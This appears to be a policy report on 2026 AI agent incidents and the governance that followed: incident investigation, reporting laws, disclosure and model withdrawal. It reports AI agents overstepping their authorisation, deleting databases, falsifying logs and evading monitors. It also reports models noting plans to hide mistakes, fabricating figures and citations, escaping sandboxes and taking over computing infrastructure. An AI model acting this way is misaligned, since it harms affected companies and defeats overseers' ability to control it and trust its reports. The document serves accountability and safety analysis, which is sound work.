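### Sorting the causes of the PocketOS accident

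*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses methods from systems safety to offer a framework for organising incident investigations. It divides possible causes into three kinds. *System* factors come from how people built the agent, for example its training data. *Contextual* factors come from the circumstances it ran in, such as a prompt injection. *Cognitive* factors concern how the agent handled the situation, such as by misunderstanding a request.

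To determine which factors contributed to an incident, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues argue that existing reporting processes rely too much on public information, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history. They want developers and deployers to keep these records and share them with investigators on request.

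The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 shows how the framework applies to ordinary customer use. The contextual factors are the best documented. They include the mismatched credential, the stray key with too much access and the interface that deleted volumes immediately. Most of this information comes from Railway and the customer, Jer Crane.

Less is public about the system factors. Crane described the rules that he and Cursor had given the agent, but an investigator would also want Cursor's harness settings and Anthropic's tests of how Claude Opus 4.6 handles credentials it happens to find. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether this was a rare lapse or something the model often does.

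The cognitive factors are the least certain. The agent may have mistakenly thought that the volume belonged to the practice system. Or it may have recognised the live database and deleted it anyway, which would be a more serious failure and would need a different remedy. The agent's reasoning from just before the command could help distinguish the two, but the confession it wrote afterwards can't do so reliably, for the same reason that Replit's agent could not explain itself.

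The three kinds of factor can overlap. For example, when compaction apparently removed Summer Yue's instruction from OpenClaw's record, a fault in the harness changed the context and left the agent misunderstanding its task. The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a way to assign each accident a single cause.

### Who pays, who sets the limits and who can withhold

Payment, the most obvious threat to an investigator's independence, was probably not the most important one in the Hugging Face case. METR took no money from OpenAI for the review, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000 and needed to read the transcripts in time.

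OpenAI's control over the scope had a clearer effect. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The May message boards and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July both fell outside these dates.

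The outside review was limited as much by its questions as by the dates it covered. The decision of 27 June to let the run continue fell within those dates, but the review's scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation. The review therefore examined in detail why the agents had behaved badly, but not why the people watching them had failed to act. Stopping the run that day might have prevented the attack, and the public has only OpenAI's account of the decision.

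OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Their private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they had to paraphrase some of the others. In return, they could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where they noted it in the report. Readers have to take their word for this, but this arrangement is much better than undisclosed cuts.

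METR's work depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. One of them has since published a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the attack "a major warning shot".

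A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report by Wijk and colleagues blamed OpenAI for the terms. They wanted a neutral investigator to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash. They said the law should require this for sufficiently severe incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

The voluntary arrangement had advantages. OpenAI handed over more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, raised the limits on how fast the investigators could analyse them, and invited them back when they found gaps. The review appeared four weeks after it began, and an official inquiry might have taken much longer. But a company has the least reason to volunteer its most embarrassing records, and OpenAI kept its own conduct out of the review. An investigator with legal powers would be most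 useful for obtaining such records and examining the company's conduct.

In February and March, before the summer's incidents, the outside evaluator METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its operators' work. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing a METR review of the break-ins involving its own models. METR would have access to all the transcripts and could run the models, although it had been unable to run the research model at OpenAI. It could then repeat Anthropic's replays instead of relying on the company's description of them.

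In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot that gives restricted access to four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Arranging access before an incident could save investigators some of the time that Wijk and colleagues spent working out which records they were missing. It will make investigations more independent only if the outside organisations can also choose what to examine and publish their findings without OpenAI's approval.

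## Which incidents must be reported

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some developers to report some incidents to the authorities. The three American laws share a narrow definition of a reportable incident, which excludes the database deletions at Replit and PocketOS and perhaps the attack on Hugging Face.

### What counts as a reportable incident

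The American definition comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to a *frontier developer*, meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, or has begun to. Such a developer must report any *critical safety incident*, which is one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
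- harm from a *catastrophic risk* that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it

A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

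An agent could therefore break into a thousand companies without causing a reportable loss of control, as long as nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion. Only the rule on deception can apply when no harm has occurred.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copy this definition almost word for word. They differ from SB 53 mainly in how quickly a developer must report and to whom.

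The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for reporting. Its "serious incidents" include a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list.

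| Law | Deadline | Recipient | Duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
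| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours, on the same basis | The state's emergency agency and its attorney general | January 2027 |

All three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California can fine a developer up to a million dollars per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). New York's limit is a million dollars for a first violation and three million for each later one.

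*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the act in March. Illinois followed on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, five days before the attack on Hugging Face's servers began. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the Illinois duties start only in 2028. The Illinois reporting clause has no later date of its own, so it appears to take effect with the act in January 2027.

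None of these laws requires a host to report an incident involving somebody else's model. Even a cloud company that has trained a frontier model only has to report incidents involving its own models. If Claude caused a critical safety incident on Amazon's servers, California law would require Anthropic to report it, although Anthropic can't read customers' prompts on those servers.

Hosts and victims may still report voluntarily. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal open to the public. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's.

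### Three cases against the definitions

The Replit deletion happened in July 2025, before any of these duties began, but it would not qualify today either. It injured nobody, and Jason Lemkin got his data back. The agent's false answer about the rollback misled a customer, which is different from deceiving the model's developer to get around the developer's monitoring. Under the EU's definition, a temporary loss of data from a demo app would hardly count as serious harm to property. Replit had the most complete records, but as the host it would have had no duty to report.

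The Hugging Face intrusion is a closer case. Nobody has published its total cost, but nothing known about it suggests injuries or a billion dollars of damage, which leaves the rule on deception. The agents got past OpenAI's network controls, and some made their logs show commands they had not run. The attack happened during an evaluation, but the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking against approved targets, not deception of OpenAI itself.

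OpenAI could still argue that the log changes were small trials that never reached its monitors, and that an attack on one company's servers did not demonstrate a risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The state could answer that hundreds of agents had carried out a cyberattack with no human oversight, which is a kind of conduct listed in the law. The wording supports either reading, and the developer has to choose one before anyone else sees the facts. Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section shows that SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't use one to find out which reading OpenAI chose. The public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

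The EU's code fits the Hugging Face case better because an intrusion into another company's production servers is plausibly a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how the code treats a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, but a small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Near misses mostly fall outside all four laws. In the case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them, so there was no harm to report. Nothing published suggests that the agent was trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring or that the case demonstrated a catastrophic risk. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the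 agents did this by deception, the case fits the American definition better than the Hugging Face attack does, whether or not it affected anyone outside OpenAI.

The American laws cover incidents that happen before a model is released, and California's reporting form has to record whether an incident arose from internal use. But none of the three laws requires a developer to tell the victim. OpenAI could have reported the Medicare portal break-in to California without telling Services Australia about the flaw.

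### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI's agents filled a German software wiki with messages in May and June, and OpenAI did not tell the public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers published their findings on Friday 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day and promised a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode didn't fit neatly into the EU code's categories of security breach or serious harm. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks.

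OpenAI published the framework on 16 September. It is separate from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. The new framework covers behaviour that the law might not require OpenAI to report. OpenAI said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

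Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes the first six reports:

- During training, an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra left notes telling itself not to be subservient to people and to disregard its usual constraints. This happened 27 times.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, also in training, left itself notes about concealing mistakes from the people overseeing it. One read, "Be transparent only if asked."
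- A model invented earnings figures after failing to find the real ones.
- A model had solved a problem by running its own code, but its instructions called for a web citation. It uploaded a file so that it would have something to cite.
- Agents used an internal software server as a message board, as they had before the Hugging Face attack.
- Agents with instructions to use only local files uploaded them to public websites so that other agents could read them.

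None of the six was as serious as the Hugging Face attack, but they are useful because they show habits that could matter more in other circumstances. An agent that leaves itself notes about hiding mistakes has done little harm in a training run, but an operator would want to know about the habit before giving the same model access to a live database.

Forlini's article gives no deadline for reports under the framework, and reports can come long after an incident. OpenAI's earliest example of invented citations dated from October 2025, eleven months before the company described it.

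The main objection is that OpenAI decides what to report. Forlini notes that a voluntary framework leaves the company free to withhold incidents. Readers would have no way to tell if it did. The reports also can't show how common the behaviour is, as OpenAI warned in a statement quoted by ITPro. OpenAI acknowledges that there is no industry-wide standard and says it wants to develop one with other developers, researchers and governments.

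### How long disclosure took

The delays varied enormously. Of the cases below, only the Replit deletion happened in ordinary customer use.

| Case | Began | First noticed | Disclosed | Time from start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | 18 July 2025 | Same day, by the customer | By 20 July, in the customer's posts | About 2 days |
| Kiro at Amazon | December 2025 | At the time, by Amazon | February 2026, by the Financial Times | About 2 months |
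| Early Claude Opus 4.6, in an Irregular test | January 2026 | August, by Anthropic | September, by Anthropic | About 8 months |
| German wiki | 24 May 2026 | 2 June, by the moderator | 4 September, by outside researchers | 103 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August, by OpenAI | 10 September, by OpenAI to Services Australia | 83 days |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | 5 and 10 days |

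Disclosure was fastest when the victim noticed the damage and was willing to publicise it. The wiki's moderator also noticed, but could not link the posts to OpenAI. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI knew about the break-in, and it emailed Services Australia at least 29 days after documenting it. A rule requiring notice to the victim within 72 hours would have brought that email forward by almost four weeks.

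A reporting deadline would have helped less in the January case, because most of the eight months passed before Anthropic knew of the break-in. Each deadline in the American laws starts when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so a developer that never searches its transcripts may never face a deadline.

Irregular's tests provide the best comparison between companies because the same contractor told four developers about similar breaches in late July. Three had disclosed a case by 5 August, but Google's became public only in September.

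### Official inquiries

Attorneys general from 15 states, including Pennsylvania, Iowa, Texas and Florida, sent OpenAI a joint letter in August (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). They demanded that the company preserve its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe. They also wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

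The Pennsylvania announcement wrongly says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which OpenAI used only internally. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird described the incident more accurately, as a badly managed security test. Reuters reports that by mid-November several attorneys general had said they were investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, is conducting a wider inquiry that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. In Australia, a parliamentary inquiry has questioned Jason Kwon of OpenAI about the Medicare break-in.

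### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations below.

The complaint claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. Its other claim is that the testing was a *public nuisance*, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The press accounts describe no separate claim that OpenAI failed to file a report under SB 53.

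Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's account gives this some support. Its staff had seen agents misusing the package server in June and let the run continue, although the company says its leaders did not know enough to see the danger. The nuisance claim looks harder to prove, because the attack directly affected only a few companies. The state argues that unsafe testing has too little value to society to justify the danger it creates for companies, government bodies and people online.

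Bonta also said the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office referred to at least 80 "cyber incidents". The figure is based on OpenAI's own reports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, the company told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks, and the incidents were not necessarily all like the attack on Hugging Face. Some could be as limited as an agent reading a public website it was not supposed to visit.

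The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about these incidents. The complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. The Vanguard USA dates the first subpoena to September, but IBTimes UK dates it to October.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, the outside review, its new safeguards and the disclosure framework, and said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office. Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*,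 but he has sued only OpenAI.

California wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000. OpenAI says it was spending more than that each day to review its agents' records. The court could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as one. Even so, an order about testing would probably affect OpenAI more than the fines.

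### Compulsory reporting on the aviation model

Supporters of compulsory reporting often cite aviation, which in the United States has two reporting systems. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots and others can report near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they promptly report this way.

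A good argument for compulsory reporting is that one company's disclosure can lead another to find its own problems. Anthropic began searching its old tests after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, and might otherwise have found its own intrusions much later. California's legislature gave a related reason in SB 53, writing that developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent and insufficient to inform the public.

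Fear of punishment is a good counterargument. OpenAI told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control, and that number is now in a lawsuit against it. Other developers may decide to write down less. The American AI laws do little to ease this fear. In Illinois the reports go directly to the attorney general, and New York's office must consider passing them on to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties. NASA's voluntary system avoids the problem because NASA is not the regulator. But legal protection for every report would also protect a company that had ignored repeated warnings, so protection makes more sense for near misses than for break-ins.

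All three states let a developer amend its first report, so developers have a weaker case if they also object that a short deadline forces them to explain an incident before they understand it. Anthropic, for example, could have reported its July cases as an operational failure and added the alignment problems in September. Publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers, which is a reason to keep an early report confidential but not to delay it.

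Deciding what should trigger a report is harder. The present American definition would produce very few reports, while a duty to report every misaligned action could overwhelm a small office with reports of incidents like Astra's notes to itself. A simpler trigger would be an agent's unauthorised access to a third party's computer system. This would cover the Hugging Face, Medicare and Irregular cases whether or not anyone was hurt, and a developer could apply it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It would leave out the Replit deletion, because the agent already had access to the database. To cover accidents like that one, a law would have to bind hosts and application companies, much as aviation rules bind airlines as well as aircraft manufacturers.

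Even complete reports would not show how often agents fail. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA's voluntary reports can't be used to estimate the total number of aviation incidents or identify a reliable trend. Compulsory reports would give a better count, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how much agents are used. Airlines record flights and hours flown, and developers would have to report how many times their agents had run and for how long.

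## Stopping or withdrawing a model after release

Reporting an incident does not stop the agent that caused it or prevent the same model from causing another for a different customer. People use "shutdown" to mean any of four measures that might. *Halting* an agent ends one run, but the operator can start another soon after. *Cutting off* a customer ends one account's access to the model. *Restricting* a model keeps it on sale but limits what it does, for example by filtering its answers. *Withdrawing* a model ends access for everyone.

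Halting an agent is enough when the problem comes from that agent's own setup, such as a stray credential. If the fault is in the model, other customers' agents have it too, and halting one leaves the rest running.

### Who can do each, and what it breaks

| Arrangement | Halt one agent | Cut off one customer | Restrict the model | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Operator; developer, if it runs the harness | Developer | Developer | Developer |
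| Cloud marketplace | Operator | Host; developer, if it runs the service | Developer, through a new version or filter; host, through its own filters | Host, for its own platform; developer directly, if it runs the service |
| Application on someone else's model | Application company or operator | Application company; whoever serves the model can usually cut off only the whole application | Application company, for tools; developer, for the model | Whoever serves the model; application company, by switching to another model |
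| Open-weight model on a rented server | Operator; host, by switching off the server | Host, for the server only | Operator, for its own copy | Nobody; each holder can delete only its own copy |
| Contractor's test environment | Contractor or developer | Either company, for the part it provides | Developer; contractor, through the sandbox | Developer, if it serves the model |

An operator can halt its own agent within seconds if the harness has a working stop control and somebody is watching. Otherwise it can take hours, even for a company that has every control. On 20 September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network restriction and used a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about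 two and a half hours later. Halting works best against agents that do their damage over hours or days, and even a much faster halt would not have prevented the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

An operator that halts a model loses one task, perhaps left half finished, while a customer that is cut off loses whatever it has built on the model. If that customer is an application company, all of its own customers lose the service too. Closing an account is technically quick, so most of the delay probably comes from deciding to do it.

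Restricting a model mainly affects honest customers whose requests resemble dangerous ones. The time it takes depends on the method. A company can edit a system prompt in an evening but may need weeks to train and test a new filter. Withdrawing a model affects every customer at once. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 took under five hours, while OpenAI took about a day to replace its sycophantic GPT-4o update with the previous version.

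### The idea of deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers plan in advance for stopping or withdrawing a model, using measures they call *deployment corrections*. Their plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. During preparation, a developer decides what will trigger a correction, who can order it, and what customers will use instead if the model becomes unavailable. The developer also states in customer contracts that it may interrupt the service.

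In an invented example of the plan, a company raises the number of requests customers can send per hour, which makes long-running agents practical. Journalists discover that somebody is using these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. It warns the others by email and helps those with safety-critical uses find a substitute. Several months later, after identifying the culprits, it lifts the limit.

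All five of their types of correction act on users or on the model as a whole, and none is a way to stop just one running agent. This gap matters more now that agents work for days.

Developers have since adopted parts of the plan. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor reports of bypassed safeguards around the clock, similar to the dedicated teams O'Brien and colleagues recommended. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert is the kind of trigger they wanted. They proposed having such measures ready before an emergency, but both of these followed one.

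### Four and a half hours in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking requests and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of Fable 5's hosts, told government officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

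The events of Friday 12 June are partly disputed. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., Washington time, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. According to White House adviser David Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). O'Brien and colleagues had warned that lost revenue and competition would discourage developers from withdrawing a model voluntarily. Anthropic also objected on technical grounds, because it considered the bypass minor.

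The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required a licence before the company gave any foreign person access to either model. This applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

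Anthropic could switch off its own services, but it needed AWS to cut off access on Amazon Bedrock. AWS posted a notice at 9:26 p.m. saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., roughly four and a half hours after the order arrived.

AWS (2026) had advertised Fable 5 as able to work for extended periods without intervention, so the withdrawal could have interrupted jobs that had been running for hours. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that running sessions failed and new requests fell back to another model without warning. This account comes from a trade publication, and neither of Anthropic's statements on the suspension describes these effects. If the account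 is right, some customers briefly faced a silently changed model as well as the loss of the one they had chosen.

A British MP said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. But it had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model they had built on for a year would have done far more damage.

### The terms of return

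Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, says the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended such a list of approved customers, but this one came two weeks after the withdrawal. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own platforms the next day and on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry soon afterwards.

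The technical condition was a new *classifier*, described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This smaller AI system checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks something, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

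Fable 5's classifiers already blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually still reach only harmless material. The new classifier widened the margin, and Anthropic conceded that it would block more ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained about blocks on coding tasks and basic biology questions.

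Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell it about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. In a letter cited by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the company's agreement to detect and address security risks as a reason for lifting the controls.

It is doubtful that the withdrawal made anyone safer. Amazon's report described software flaws that Fable 5 had found and included one exploit. Anthropic says several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the report can repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who was shown the report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response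 was "way out of line" with its contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself.

Anthropic is drafting a scale for such disputes with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, so it might score high on the other two. A developer and a government could agree on all four scores and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

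### Who can order a withdrawal

A government can order companies to use the controls in the table, though it holds none of them itself. Its authority in this case was uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had for years held that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user never sees the model's weights or source code, which makes it hard to call an answer to a prompt a "release" of the technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. In July a Commerce official told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

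Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would also help customers judge how likely they are to lose access to a model. It would need a faster route for emergencies, because an attacker could act before a full review is finished.

### Stopping before release

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and that it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

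The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up on difficult tasks. Customers want this improvement, but it can make an agent less likely to stop safely when it can finish a task only by going out of scope.

Shelving a model before release spares customers the disruption of a withdrawal. It does less to protect outsiders, because the company can still run the model itself. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI is still refining the underlying model. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

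A pause in training does affect work inside the company. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's highest level of hacking ability. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models.

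That second pause lasted 11 days. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training no longer has internet access.

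The pause therefore led to repairs as well as delay, but outsiders can't yet tell how complete the repairs are. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. This matters because a company can't halt an agent whose actions it doesn't see. OpenAI says it has fixed every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

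### Copies that nobody can recall

The models Anthropic tested against Amazon's report included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight family. Anthropic says it could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and write the same exploit. If the government had also wanted to withdraw K2.7 on 12 June, it could have ordered American cloud companies to stop serving the model and Hugging Face to remove the files, and they might have done so by that evening. But anyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have had a working copy and could have shared it. Nobody has a complete list of who holds such copies.

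Removing a model from the main hosts would still have some effect. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so many customers rent access and could not easily run the model themselves. Removal would have little effect on a criminal group or foreign government with its own hardware. Restrictions have the same limit, since nobody can make the holders of other copies install a filter or a safer version.

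Copies of a closed model can also be outside its developer's control. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to be careful when a partner holds the weights, as AWS does on Bedrock. The June withdrawal worked on Bedrock because AWS did what Anthropic asked. If somebody stole the weights, Anthropic could not recall them, just as Moonshot cannot recall Kimi.

Models with published weights cannot be recalled, which is an advantage for some customers. After the Fable 5 suspension, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that if others control your infrastructure, they can unplug it. But a developer that publishes weights has to find serious faults before publication, because it cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

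### After the agent has acted

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. If Anthropic had stopped Claude Mythos 5 the moment it published its malicious software package, the package would have stayed on PyPI until the registry removed it. Cutting off a customer's account doesn't cancel the passwords the customer's agent has collected for other systems. Only the owners of those systems can do that. If the agent has posted the passwords on a message board, other agents can keep using them.

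Restricting or withdrawing a model affects only future requests. If someone used Fable 5 to find a software flaw before 12 June, the model's new classifier cannot undo that discovery, and the software itself has to be repaired.

Withdrawing a model can also make recovery harder if the customer was relying on the same model to repair the damage. It can obstruct an investigation too. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack could not replay the agents' decisions because OpenAI had locked the research model away. The most drastic correction that O'Brien and colleagues list is to destroy the model and its components, which would permanently prevent such replays. A developer can avoid this by keeping a secured copy for investigators, but it then has to prevent the theft of a model it considers too dangerous to run.

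## Do the incidents show that control of released systems is failing?

Anthropic and AWS withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all its users in under five hours, so they still controlled access to it. But in November 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference, "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening." His example, Hindustan Times reports, was the Hugging Face attack. He said the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

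To get from such events to the conclusion that control of released systems is failing, an argument needs four premises:

1. People lost control of AI systems in the 2026 incidents.
2. Models can do after release what they did in tests.
3. Customers' platforms restrict agents no more tightly than the test environments did.
4. Models' capabilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them.

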